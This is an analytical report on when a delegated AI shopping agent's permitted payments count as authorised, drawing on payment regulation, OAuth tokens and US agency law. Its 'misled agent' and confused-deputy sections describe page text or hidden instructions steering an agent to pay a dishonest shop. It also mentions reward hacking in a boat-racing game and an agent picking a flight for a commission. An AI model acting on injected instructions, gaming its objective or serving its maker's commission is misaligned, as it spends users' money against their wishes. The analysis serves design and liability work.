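# Authorised and intended actions in delegated AI agents: what payment law and payment disputes show

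## Why a permitted action can still be unwanted

An AI agent is a program that acts for someone, for example by booking, buying, sending messages or moving money, often without showing the person each step. The people who build and use agents control them mainly through permissions, such as a login, a spending limit or a list of approved shops. An agent can stay within its permissions and still do many things the person never wanted, and somebody then has to decide whether the action counts as the person's own. Banks and courts have decided similar cases for decades, involving cards lent to relatives and passwords given to employees, so much of the practical experience on the subject comes from payment law and payment disputes.

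Four imaginary purchases show how a permitted action can still be unwanted. In each, the agent uses valid credentials and stays within a spending limit the buyer set.

1. *The unusable flight.* The buyer asks for a trip under $600. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $540 with a one-hour connection, and in that hour the traveller must clear customs and recheck bags.
2. *The wrong quantity.* The buyer asks for 5 apples. The agent orders 500, and the bill is still under the limit.
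3. *The misled agent.* Text on a dishonest shop's page leads the agent to pay $400 for goods that do not exist.
4. *The change of mind.* The agent makes an acceptable choice. The buyer regrets it later and tells the bank that the purchase was unauthorised.

The tight connection comes from *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a note by the US law firm Goodwin, which also warns merchants about buyers who file formal disputes over purchases they simply regret. The apples are a harsher version of a case in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade body for US retail banks. In that case, the agent takes "five" to mean pounds by weight and buys about twenty apples. The lawyer Frances Coyle raises the problem of the deceived agent for British law in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, and calls it a gap in liability.

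A bank's log of a card payment usually holds the merchant's name, the amount, the time, the credential and whether the credential passed its check. All four purchases can leave the same kind of entry, showing a valid credential, an amount under the limit and a payment to the merchant. The log has no field for a connection time, a number of apples or the shopper's instruction. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference, notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The airline knows about the connection and the grocer knows about the 500 apples, but the company that runs the agent probably holds the instruction. Customers tend to ring the bank first, although it has the least information. It can't treat all four buyers alike without either refunding someone who merely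 regrets a purchase or refusing a victim of fraud.

### What the words mean

Suppose a woman gives her nephew a prepaid card and its PIN and asks him to buy something for dinner. The card holds $40 and works only in food shops. He spends $35 on prawns, not knowing that she is allergic to shellfish.

The woman is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The nephew is her agent. A *delegated agent* is an AI system that, like him, acts for a principal who does not approve each action.

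*Authentication* means checking that a request comes from the person, device or program identified as its sender. Here the terminal checks the card and the PIN. Both are genuine, so the check succeeds even though the cardholder is at home.

*Scope* is the set of actions, resources, amounts and times that a credential permits. This card permits $40 of food, and prawns are food.

*Consent* is the principal's agreement to an action or a class of actions, given in a form that the relevant rule recognises. She agreed to a class, "something for dinner". Whether words spoken in a living room count as consent depends on the rule. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, as Coyle explains, the payer must consent in the form agreed with the payment provider, which in practice is usually a PIN or a fingerprint at the moment of payment.

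*Intent* is what the principal wanted done, as distinct from what she permitted or said. She wanted a dinner she could eat. (Lawyers and computer scientists read intent in several competing ways, from the literal words to the purpose behind them.)

So the prawn purchase was authenticated, within scope and arguably consented to, but the aunt did not intend it. The word *authorised* causes confusion here because it only means "permitted by the rule under discussion". The card's rules permit the purchase, though the aunt would have forbidden it if anyone had asked. She and the card company can disagree about whether it was authorised, and each can be right under a different rule.

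The same terms pull the four test purchases apart:

| Purchase | Authentication | Scope | What the principal agreed to in advance | What the principal wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusable flight | Passes | Passes | A trip under $600 | A trip that a traveller can complete |
| Wrong quantity | Passes | Passes | Five apples | Five apples |
| Misled agent | Passes | Passes | Goods of a certain kind, within the limit | Goods that exist |
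| Change of mind | Passes | Passes | A purchase of this kind | This purchase, until the regret set in |

Only the apple order plainly contradicts the buyer's instruction, so anyone who compared the order with the request would catch the error. The flight booking doesn't contradict anything the buyer said. In the case of the misled agent, the order may match the request perfectly, and the false information is on the shop's page. In the change-of-mind case, there was no error to find at the time of purchase.

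### What delegation changes

At an ordinary online checkout, the buyer sees the items and the total before pressing a button to pay. Pressing it gives consent to that particular payment, and is also decent evidence that the buyer intended to buy those items. When an agent pays, consent no longer comes with that evidence. The Consumer Bankers Association describes the authorisation of an agent's payment as "prospective and conditional" because the consumer sets parameters beforehand, takes no active part at the moment of payment, and may hear about it only from a notice afterwards.

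People have long consented to payments in advance through automatic bill payment, with little concern. But an order to pay the electric bill on the 15th fixes the payee, the date and the purpose, and leaves nothing to decide. The association contrasts it with a request to find and buy the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old, which sets a price ceiling and gives the child's age. The agent chooses the shop, the model and the warranty, and decides whether a refurbished machine will do. The buyer has agreed to the result only by agreeing to let the agent choose. The difficulty comes more from the consent being general than from its being given in advance.

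Goodwin expects disputes over details the parties didn't mention, because nobody can specify every contingency in advance. In the flight example, the firm thinks the traveller could argue that the booking was unauthorised because a usable ticket was an implicit condition. The bankers' association gives the examples of a shopper who forgets to mention limited freezer space and a traveller who asks for a hotel room without saying it must be near the conference centre. In January 2026 it judged that agents had limited ability to notice such gaps and ask about them. Models have improved considerably since. A better model will more often guess the missing condition or ask about it, but it still can't work out the size of the freezer from an instruction that omits it.

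Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, describes an agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly drops the checked bags. Every payment was authorised and every merchant delivered. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also runs an AI company, concludes that authorising an agent to spend is not the same as authorising it to judge.

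A principal who asks an agent to plan a holiday is asking it to use judgement, and has therefore accepted some choices that will turn out to be disappointing. A disappointing hotel may be one of them, but a booking for the wrong weekend probably is not if the principal gave the dates. It is unclear how much judgement the principal handed over, and how bad that judgement can be before the result no longer counts as the principal's own.

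Payment rules offer little help when a permitted action is unwanted, because they developed on the assumption that a person is present at the point of payment. Coyle points out that Britain's system of strong customer authentication, which requires extra proof of identity for many payments, assumes that a person exercises judgement when authorising a payment. One way to bring that person back is to make users review the merchant's terms before each purchase. Goodwin finds that this would reduce the risk but also make the product less attractive. Wagman regards an agent that needs approval every time as a faster checkout button.

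### Before the act and after it

People use the word "authorised" both when deciding, before an agent acts, whether it should take an action and when deciding afterwards who is responsible for that action. This makes the two questions easy to confuse.

Before it pays, the agent has the instruction and the shop's page, and it may be able to message the principal. Stopping to ask delays the purchase and causes some irritation. After it pays, somebody has to bear the loss from an unwanted purchase, even if everyone involved behaved sensibly.

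The two questions can have different answers. In the apples example, the agent plainly should not have ordered 500. Yet by Goodwin's account of US law, a buyer who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is generally responsible towards the bank for what follows, with exceptions for a revocation the bank knew about or a breach of the bank's own security procedures. Any claim against the agent's provider is separate and much less settled. In the change-of-mind example, the agent did what it should have done, but the buyer may still get the money back from a credit card issuer by describing regret as a failure of delivery or acceptance. In practice, the merchant then bears the loss.

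Fraud shows the difference between authorised and intended payments most clearly. In authorised push payment fraud, the victim is deceived into making the payment personally. Coyle notes that Britain's reimbursement regime for this fraud moves the loss even though the payment remains formally authorised. It is much less clear what happens to the misled agent's $400, where the fraudster deceived software and no human assessed the payment when it was made.

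Whether a refund is granted is therefore poor evidence of whether an agent acted well. A developer who used successful disputes to count an agent's mistakes could miss the mistake with the apples and wrongly include the change of mind.

The rule for who bears a loss can affect what people do to prevent it. Wagman names five parties who might have to cover the loss: a user whose request was unclear, the company behind the model that misunderstood it, a merchant whose own agent bargained the terms down, the platform that ranked the options, and the firm that carried out the payment. Wagman would decide in advance who bears it, for example by asking who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The card industry also set a rule in advance during the move to chip cards, when it made whichever party had not adopted the chip bear certain counterfeit losses. This gave shops and banks a reason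 to adopt the chip before a loss occurred.

### Why payments are a good place to look

Lawmakers and card networks have had to answer these questions in writing for payments. The US Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978, when electronic payments were as new as agent purchases are today, according to the Consumer Bankers Association. The act limits what consumers owe for many kinds of unauthorised transfer. Card networks added their own protections, including the chargeback, which reverses a card payment after a dispute.

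The rules also assign the burden of proof. In Britain the payment provider must show that it authenticated and executed the transaction correctly, and it must substantiate any allegation that the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. Designers of software permission systems have rarely had to think about this. Payment disputes are also numerous, because people contact their bank when a payment goes wrong, whether or not the bank is at fault.

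The analogy is limited because a mistaken card payment can usually be refunded, while a chargeback can't recover a folder an agent has deleted or undo its emailing a confidential file to the wrong person. Payment practice is therefore likely to be more useful for deciding who is responsible for an action than whether an agent should take it. Some payments can't be reversed either. For example, x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay in digital dollars, settles instantly and had no mechanism for reversals when the association described it.

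### Where things stand in late 2026

Agents do buy things now, though not many. *Agentic BFCM* (Forter, 2026), a data page from a company that sells fraud prevention to online shops, counts 197 times as many agent orders between 26 and 30 November as in the 2025 peak season. The multiple is that large mostly because there were so few such orders a year earlier. The average agent order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), drawing on *The New York Times*, reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in agent-placed orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion Stripe handled over the same days in 2025. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions.

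Some of these agents still need the user's approval to pay. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced on 13 November that its agents could pay without seeing the user's card details, with a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. Steele (2026) describes these steps in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. In early December the service reached more American Express cardholders, and Apetrei (2026) confirms in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* that the agent still waits for approval. It is therefore not yet a delegated agent, in the sense defined above, for the payment itself.

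Other customers have given an agent their card number or bank login instead of waiting for a wallet. By October, banks had detected personal agents operating in customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. In November, JPMorgan Chase began blocking agents that shop with card details supplied by its customers, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reported. Other US banks warned customers that they would bear any losses incurred through an agent.

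Who should pay remains contested. Digital Transactions (2026), a trade magazine, described responsibility for agent purchases that go wrong as unsettled after the US Payments Forum, an industry group, took up the issue in March. In June Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, asked whether Congress should deal with payments that go wrong because an agent did something unauthorised (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* tells consumers that banks will treat a wrong purchase as authorised, much as if the customer had lent someone a card, and names American Express as the only card provider that covers such errors. A New York enforcement attorney on the panel that PYMNTS covered in November would instead put the loss on the AI provider whose software exceeded its instructions.

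## What authentication and permission checks prove

All four test purchases pass authentication and stay within scope, so each buyer is complaining about something these checks did not catch. Following one request through a payment system that works properly helps show why. The example here is the $540 flight, assuming that the traveller banks in Europe and has connected the agent to the bank through an official channel instead of handing over a card number.

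| Step | What the bank receives | What it checks | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | A password and a response from a registered phone | Both match its records | Somebody has the traveller's password and phone |
| Grant | A click on a page that lists the agent's permissions | The click comes from the logged-in session | Whoever logged in agreed to those permissions |
| Agent's sign-in | A secret or signature from the agent's software | It matches a registered program | The request comes from software that holds that program's key |
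| Request | An access token and an order to pay an airline $540 | The token is genuine and current, and covers the order | The order falls within the grant |
| Payer's approval | A code for $540 and this airline | The code fits the amount and the payee | Somebody with the traveller's credentials approved that sum to that airline |
| Execution | The same order | Funds, account status and signs of fraud | The bank can pay and has found no reason to refuse |

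Passing a check at one step does not prove that an agent is authorised for the next. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular request. They want systems to check authority every time an agent calls a tool, instead of trusting one broad credential from the start. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permission to read a document, for example, need not include permission to send it to anyone.

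The one-hour connection appears in none of the six rows, because the payment order carries only a sum and a payee.

### Proof that the payer is there

European law requires *strong customer authentication* when a payer accesses a payment account online or places an electronic payment order, with some exemptions. The payer must supply at least two of three kinds of proof: something only the payer knows, such as a password; something only the payer has, such as a registered phone; and something the payer is, such as a fingerprint. The proofs must be independent, so that a breach of one does not compromise the others.

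The requirement comes from the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) of 2015, which gives agents no special treatment, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026). A new Payment Services Regulation would keep the requirement largely as it is, according to the final compromise text of 17 April 2026 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). One change would let a bank accept two biometric proofs, such as a face and a fingerprint, if it can demonstrate that they are independent.

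For a remote payment, the authentication must also be linked to a specific amount and a specific payee. In a typical design, the bank's app displays "$540" and the airline's name, and the traveller approves with a fingerprint. The phone then uses a secret key to calculate a code:

code = F(key, amount, payee, one-time number)

The bank does the same calculation and compares the results. If a fraudster has replaced the airline's account with another, or changed $540 to $5,400, the codes differ and the payment fails. This protects well against tampering between the payer's approval and the payment.

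An authentication code tied to a specific amount and payee is hard to use when consent is given in advance. Suppose a traveller asks an agent on Monday for a trip under $600, when neither the exact amount nor the payee is known. The agent finds a fare on Tuesday night, while the traveller is asleep. Monday's login can't supply the code, because it couldn't be calculated until the agent chose the flight.

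The agent could wake the traveller and ask for a fingerprint. ChatGPT Wallet works roughly this way, with the user approving every purchase. That satisfies the rule, but the agent is no longer making the payment decision alone. The traveller could instead give the agent the password and let it read the codes on the phone. The check would then pass without proving that the traveller was there, because it relies on only the payer knowing or having the credentials.

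A third arrangement is a wallet that the traveller fills in advance. The law firm Freshfields (2026) describes such wallets, which let an agent spend up to a capped budget without approval of each payment. The strong check suits the top-up because the amount and the recipient are both known. It doesn't cover the agent's later payment to the airline, and whether that payment needs its own code is a separate legal question.

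Under the compromise text, the European Banking Authority would base exemptions from the full check on the level of fraud risk, the amount, how often the payment recurs, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer. An earlier instruction to an agent is not one of these criteria. Small or low-risk agent purchases could still qualify on the same grounds as any other purchase, but the bank could always insist on the full check.

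### Whether an agent's purchase can count as the merchant's

The exemption for *merchant-initiated transactions* seems to suit agents. In these transactions the merchant starts the payment and the customer does nothing, as when a gym charges a member's card every month. The member goes through strong customer authentication when setting up the arrangement online with the bank's involvement, and the later charges need no further check. If an agent's purchase counted as one of these, the traveller could authenticate on Monday and the agent could make the purchase on Tuesday without the traveller doing anything more.

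Berryman (2026), who writes about payment authentication from inside the industry, argues in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* that such a purchase is not a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), because a customer who tells an agent "buy me this" has triggered the payment. Berryman bases this on the position adopted in the autumn by the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

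The compromise text bears this out. It sets several conditions for a merchant-initiated transaction, and the flight fails at least two of them. The payer must have given a *mandate*, meaning a recorded permission to take payment, to the payee. The traveller gave permission to the agent, and on Monday nobody knew which airline would be paid. The mandate must also rest on an agreement between payer and payee for products or services, and the traveller had no such agreement with any airline. The payments must also need no specific action by the payer to set them off. A separate article lifts the strong check from payments initiated by the payee only where they occur "without any interaction or involvement of the payer". (The Council's later version numbers its articles differently, but Berryman finds the definition unchanged in substance.)

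Two other provisions support the same conclusion. The compromise text recognises payment orders that somebody places on the payer's behalf, a description that fits an agent's order much better than a merchant's. It also covers payment initiation services, which are licensed firms that place an order at a user's request from an account held elsewhere. Payments through those firms still need a code linked to the amount and payee, so it would be odd to exempt an unlicensed agent that does much the same job.

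The point about who triggers the payment is weaker for standing instructions. Suppose a buyer tells an agent to order coffee whenever the price drops below $10. Three weeks later the price drops, and the agent orders without further action by the buyer. One could argue that the buyer did not trigger that payment. The purchase would still fail the other conditions, because the buyer gave permission to the agent, not to the coffee shop.

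A buyer can still give a standing mandate to the merchant itself and authenticate when setting it up, which could work for a regular grocer. The compromise text similarly allows recurring bank transfers, including transfers of varying amounts, if the payer and payee have agreed on how often they occur and when the amount can change. Neither option suits an agent that searches the market for a flight, because both require the payer to know the payee beforehand.

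A merchant cannot prove what a payment is by labelling it. Berryman notes that 3-D Secure, the card networks' system for authenticating online payments, allows a request for an agent's purchase to carry the tag "other payment". The tag records only what the sender claims the payment is.

None of this is law yet. The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none, according to voting results cited in Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026), although The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) dates the adoption to 5 November. The European Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to hold a final vote on 14 December. Further changes seem unlikely. The committee's chair wrote to the Council in May under the heading "Early second reading agreement" (European Parliament's *Council's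 position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (2026)), and Berryman reports that she undertook to recommend the text unamended. The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably not before autumn 2028. Until then PSD2 applies, and it does not define a merchant-initiated transaction.

### What an access token can hold

The fourth row of the table depends on a different technology, OAuth, which is the standard behind the buttons that let one app use an account at another company without learning the password. The traveller logs in at the bank, sees what the agent is asking for and agrees. The bank then issues the agent an *access token*, a digital pass that the agent presents with each request.

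Basic OAuth describes permission with short labels called scopes, such as "read balance" or "make payments". A newer extension replaces the label with structured details, so that a token can contain an amount or a payee. A detailed token for the flight might hold the following:

```
Subject:        the traveller
Actor:          the travel agent program
Audience:       the bank's payment service
Expires:        Friday, 18:00
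Permission:     make one payment
  Amount:       up to $600
  Merchant:     airlines only
  Travel date:  12 March
```

The *audience* is the service that should accept the token, so an airline cannot take a token meant for its own booking system and use it at the bank. The *expiry* limits how long a stolen token is useful. Most real tokens are less precise than this one. According to Zhou and Zhang, the main protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other have coarse-grained permissions.

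The bank can compare $540 with the limit and see that the merchant is an airline. It can't check the travel date, because an ordinary payment order doesn't include one. A field in a token is useful only if whoever checks the token has the information to compare it with.

The token has no field for whether a ticket is usable. The traveller could add a field requiring a connection of at least two hours, and a booking site that checked it would have rejected this flight. But somebody would have to think of connections before the agent started looking, and the next trip might fail because of a transit visa or a change of airport. Whether a ticket is usable depends on the traveller's passport, luggage and walking speed, and on the queue at customs, and no server can look all of that up in a token.

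### Passing permissions on

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents. For example, the travel agent program might use a second program to deal with one airline. Under OAuth's *token exchange*, the first program sends its token to the bank's authorisation server and requests a new one for the second program. The new token can name the traveller as the subject and the second program as the actor, so the bank can see who is acting and on whose behalf.

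When one token is exchanged for another, the second should permit only what the first permits (S₂ ⊆ S₁). If the first allows $600 at any airline until Friday, the second might allow $540 at one airline until midnight, but it must not allow $700. Token exchange doesn't guarantee this by itself, so the authorisation server has to enforce it when issuing the new token.

Some tokens enforce the rule mathematically. In a design called macaroons, the bank starts with a secret key K and a function H that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Each new condition changes the token's signature:

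s₀ = H(K, token number)

s₁ = H(s₀, "up to $600")

s₂ = H(s₁, "airlines only")

The agent passes on the list of conditions and the latest signature, s₂. The second program can add "before midnight" and calculate s₃ without asking the bank. It can't remove "airlines only", because it would need s₁, which it can't calculate from s₂. The bank knows K, so it can repeat the whole calculation and reject a token with a missing condition.

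This guarantee helps only if the first token grants the right permissions. Zhou and Zhang note that some systems use a model to choose those permissions. If the model mistakenly allows $6,000, every later token can correctly narrow the permissions and still allow far more than the traveller wanted.

The rule also doesn't limit total spending. Suppose the travel program sends two assistants to two airlines and gives each a token for one payment of up to $600. Each buys a $540 seat. Neither token allows more than the original, but the traveller has spent $1,080 on two flights. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the field's main unsolved problems. One system in Zhou and Zhang's survey keeps a running record of budgets and past actions, but its guarantee depends on deciding requests one at a time. Otherwise both assistants could ask at the same moment and each find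 the full $600 available.

An assistant may also keep acting after permission is withdrawn. If the traveller cancels the trip on Wednesday, for example, a token valid until Friday may still work. The bank can prevent this by checking that each token is still active before accepting it, but it has to know about every token derived from the original.

### The confused deputy

So far, each token has at least served the traveller's own request. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a different failure. A compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run, had permission to write files in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some debugging output and gave the name of the billing file as the destination. The user had no right to write to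 that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

Every permission check worked as designed, and nobody had stolen a password or broken into anything. The compiler, acting as the deputy, used a permission it held for its own work to serve somebody else's purpose.

Hardy's remedy was to require the user to give the compiler a *capability* instead of a file name. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. A user without access to the billing file would have no such reference to give.

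The misled agent fits the same pattern. The dishonest shop has no right to the buyer's $400, but the agent has a valid credential and permission to spend it. Text on the shop's page leads the agent to use that permission for the shop's benefit. Surapani and colleagues treat such attacks as a way around authorisation, in which an attacker uses untrusted content to exploit the user's authority. The page is dangerous because the agent reads its text and may also spend money there.

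How much Hardy's remedy helps depends on what the page contains. If the page contains a hidden instruction to send $400 to an unrelated account, a token that permits payment only to approved shops will stop the payment. If the page advertises a camera that doesn't exist, the token is much less useful, because the buyer wanted the agent to choose a shop and pay it for a camera, and this is that kind of payment. A person shopping without an agent might have been fooled by the same page.

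The agent has to read the price and description to shop, so telling it to ignore the page won't work either. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence an agent's decision from a source that may grant authority. The shop can tell the agent that the camera costs $400, but it can't raise the buyer's limit to $800. Some newer systems enforce this by tracking where each instruction came from, and others compare each action with the user's request. A false description of the camera can get past the first kind because it contains no instruction.

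### After every check has passed

In the strictest version, the token is narrow and the payer approves each payment with a code linked to the amount and payee. The bank then has good evidence that somebody with the payer's credentials approved that amount to that payee, and that nobody changed either afterwards. These checks let the bank reject a stolen card number or a payment redirected to another account.

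That last approval would be more useful for some of the four purchases than for others. The buyer of the apples might notice that the total is far too high, although the code covers the total but not the number of apples. The traveller would see $540 and an airline's name, just as they would with a correct booking. The victim of the dishonest shop would see the shop's name and the expected price. When the buyer has changed their mind, the approval is useful evidence for the merchant because it suggests that the buyer agreed to the payment at the time.

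Osborne Clarke expects disputes to depend on whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it. The firm recommends recording who consented, what the agent was allowed to do, which limits and extra checks applied, and what the agent then did. Such a record could settle whether the traveller approved paying $540 to the airline. To help settle the dispute over the connection, it would also need to include the traveller's original request and the itinerary, and somebody would still have to decide whether "a trip under $600" included time to clear customs.

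## How an instruction is read: agency law and the meanings of intent

Whether "a trip under $600" includes time to clear customs depends on what the traveller intended, which could mean at least four things:

- *The literal words.* The traveller intended any trip that costs less than $600.
- *The reasonable reading.* The traveller intended what a sensible agent would have understood from the request and the circumstances.
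- *The actual state of mind.* The traveller intended whatever the traveller had in mind at the time.
- *Hypothetical approval.* The traveller intended any booking that the traveller would have accepted if the agent had asked.

For most purchases the four agree. They come apart over the unusable flight and the change of mind:

| Meaning of intent | Did the traveller intend the unusable flight? | Did the buyer intend the purchase they now regret? |
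|---|---|---|
| Literal words | Yes | Yes |
| Reasonable reading | Probably not | Yes |
| Actual state of mind | Unclear, if the traveller never thought about connections | Yes when the agent paid, no when the buyer complained |
| Hypothetical approval | No, if the agent had mentioned customs | It depends on when the agent asks and what the buyer knows by then |

### Where each meaning runs into trouble

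The literal reading is the easiest to check, because it needs only the request and the receipt, but it allows the flight. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares several things an AI system could follow, starting with instructions, and finds that researchers broadly reject very literal obedience. In one of the paper's examples, a system that learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

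Gabriel's next option is expressed intentions, meaning what the person meant by the instruction. To follow them, a system may need to know a lot about language and the customs that give words their implied meaning. This option is close to the reasonable reading, and it handles the flight well, since people who ask for a trip normally want to reach their destination.

Even a perfect record of the traveller's thoughts might not settle the dispute. Gabriel cites the philosopher Bratman's view that intentions belong to larger plans, which are usually partial and leave details for later. This traveller had a trip and a price in mind but may never have thought about connections. Also, only the traveller can report what they were thinking, and by the time anyone asks, they want a refund, which could bias their account.

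An agent could look at behaviour instead, which Gabriel calls following *revealed preferences*. Past bookings might show that the traveller always chose connections of two hours or more. But many preferences can explain the same behaviour. The traveller might fear missing flights, enjoy airport lounges or have found longer connections cheaper. An agent can also learn little from behaviour about situations that rarely arise. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, partly because people click on things that do them no good. They are especially unhelpful in the change-of-mind case, because buying the item and demanding a refund reveal opposite preferences.

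Hypothetical approval resembles what Gabriel calls *informed preferences*, meaning what a person would want if rational and informed. It gives the right answer in the flight case, but it is too favourable to the buyer in the change-of-mind case, because a buyer who had known how the coat would look at home would never have ordered it. With enough information, buyers would have refused almost every purchase they later regretted. The test works only if the information is limited, for example to what the agent could have told the buyer at the time.

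Gabriel also considers a person's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them. An agent that followed only its principal's interests might buy a better flight for $640, or refuse to buy the cake its principal asked for. Interests may sensibly limit what an agent should help with, but they are a poor guide to what a principal has authorised, because people are entitled to authorise things that are bad for them.

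The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. A system that buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them is still aligned, even if the operator prefers oranges. Christiano also expects an aligned system to consider whether a question is worth interrupting the operator for.

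By this definition, an agent that left the traveller with a useless ticket because it overlooked the customs queue is aligned if it was trying to help, but one that chose the same flight because the airline paid its maker a commission is not. So we can't tell from an agent's alignment in this sense whether a particular purchase was authorised. Christiano also concedes that "what the operator wants" is unclear, and counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

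### What the agent could reasonably believe

Judges developing agency law, which governs people who act for others, have had to choose among these meanings. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the American rules. A Restatement is a summary of judge-made law that US courts often follow, although it is not a statute.

Under section 2.01, an agent has *actual authority* if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wishes the agent to act that way, based on what the principal has communicated. Authority therefore depends on the reasonable reading of the instruction at the time of the act. An agent who sincerely but unreasonably takes "5 apples" to mean 500 has no actual authority to order 500. If the agent did have authority when it placed an order, the buyer's regret a week later does not remove it.

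Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, reproduces section 2.02, which explains how to interpret an instruction. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning applies, however odd it is. Otherwise, the words mean what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take them to mean in context. The context includes any circumstances the agent has notice of and the agent's duty of loyalty to the principal.

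Under the same section, an agent may also do things the principal never mentioned, if they are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives as the agent reasonably understands them. If a principal asks a driver to take a parcel across the country, the driver may buy petrol on the principal's behalf but may not sell a house.

One of the casebook's exercises resembles a problem an AI agent could face at an online checkout. Paul hires Adam to buy rare gaming books. The seller, an enemy from Paul's schooldays, adds a clause to the sales contract that sends Paul's claims over childhood bullying to arbitration. Adam has authority to buy books but not to sign that contract. A court reached a similar result in 2018 in a case about a lawyer who was hired for tax and estate planning and had signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form. An AI agent probably has authority to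 accept a shop's ordinary terms of sale, because most online purchases require it. By the same reasoning, it does not have authority to give up rights unrelated to the purchase.

The flight is probably outside the agent's actual authority. The agent had notice of the short connection from the itinerary, and a competent travel agent would know what passengers have to do in that time. A reasonable person in that position would not think the traveller wanted this ticket. The argument is weaker if most passengers make the connection, since some travellers would accept the risk for a low fare.

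The misled agent may have had authority even though the purchase turned out badly. If the shop looked genuine, a reasonable agent would have believed the principal wanted the camera. A hidden instruction on the page could not have given the agent authority, because authority has to come from what the principal communicated.

Under section 3.09, authority can also end without anyone withdrawing it, if circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Suppose the traveller's conference is cancelled on Wednesday and the news arrives in an inbox that the agent reads. The access token may work until Friday, but the authority to book has probably ended. This is a form of hypothetical approval, limited to what the agent could reasonably conclude from what it knew. If the traveller withdraws the instruction directly, the authority ends under section 3.10 once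 the agent has notice.

### What the seller could reasonably believe

A restaurant owner tells her manager never to order more than $1,000 of wine at a time. The manager, who has bought the restaurant's wine for years, orders $1,500 worth from the usual merchant. The manager had no actual authority for that order, but the owner probably has to pay for it.

The reason is *apparent authority*, which section 2.03 defines as a power to affect the principal's legal relations with a third party. It exists when the third party reasonably believes the agent has authority and the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Here the owner put the manager in charge of buying wine and paid the earlier bills. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) distinguishes this from actual authority, which depends on the agent's own reasonable belief.

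Lawyers have long disputed the basis of this rule. Barnes (2021) quotes an 1891 article by Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, who thought that a principal who employs an agent leads the public to assume the agent has certain powers. Others rely on *estoppel*, which stops people from denying what they led others to believe. The practical case for the rule is strong on either account. The merchant had no way to see the $1,000 limit, while the owner could have mentioned it to the merchant or chosen a more careful manager. Without the rule, a cautious merchant would have to ring the owner about every order.

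The order binds the owner to the merchant even though the manager had no actual authority to place it. The owner can still bring a claim against the manager, who had a duty under section 8.09 to act only within actual authority.

If the same rules applied to AI agents, the airline would have a good claim to keep the $540, because it received an ordinary booking from a customer's account and could not see the conversation that led to it. The grocer's claim would be weaker. The household usually buys five apples, so a reasonable grocer might wonder whether an order for 500 was a mistake. The dishonest shop would have no claim, because it knew it was deceiving the agent.

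The seller may not even know that an agent is involved. In ordinary agency law the hidden party is usually the principal, as when a developer buys land through an intermediary to keep the price down. Section 2.06 prevents such a principal from relying on private instructions that a seller would not have expected. When an AI agent shops through its user's account, the seller sees the buyer's name and the agent is hidden instead, so the seller has even less reason to suspect a private limit.

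Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. Under section 3.11, it continues until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. A buyer who tells an agent to stop ordering from a supplier may therefore need to tell the supplier too. Goodwin notes that US credit card rules borrow this idea by accepting actual, implied or apparent authority for a payment.

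### Approval after the fact

A principal can also accept an unauthorised act later. Section 4.01 of the Restatement calls this *ratification* and treats the act as if the agent had acted with actual authority. The principal can ratify by saying so, or through conduct that reasonably implies consent. A buyer who learns of the 500 apples and starts making cider from them has probably ratified the order.

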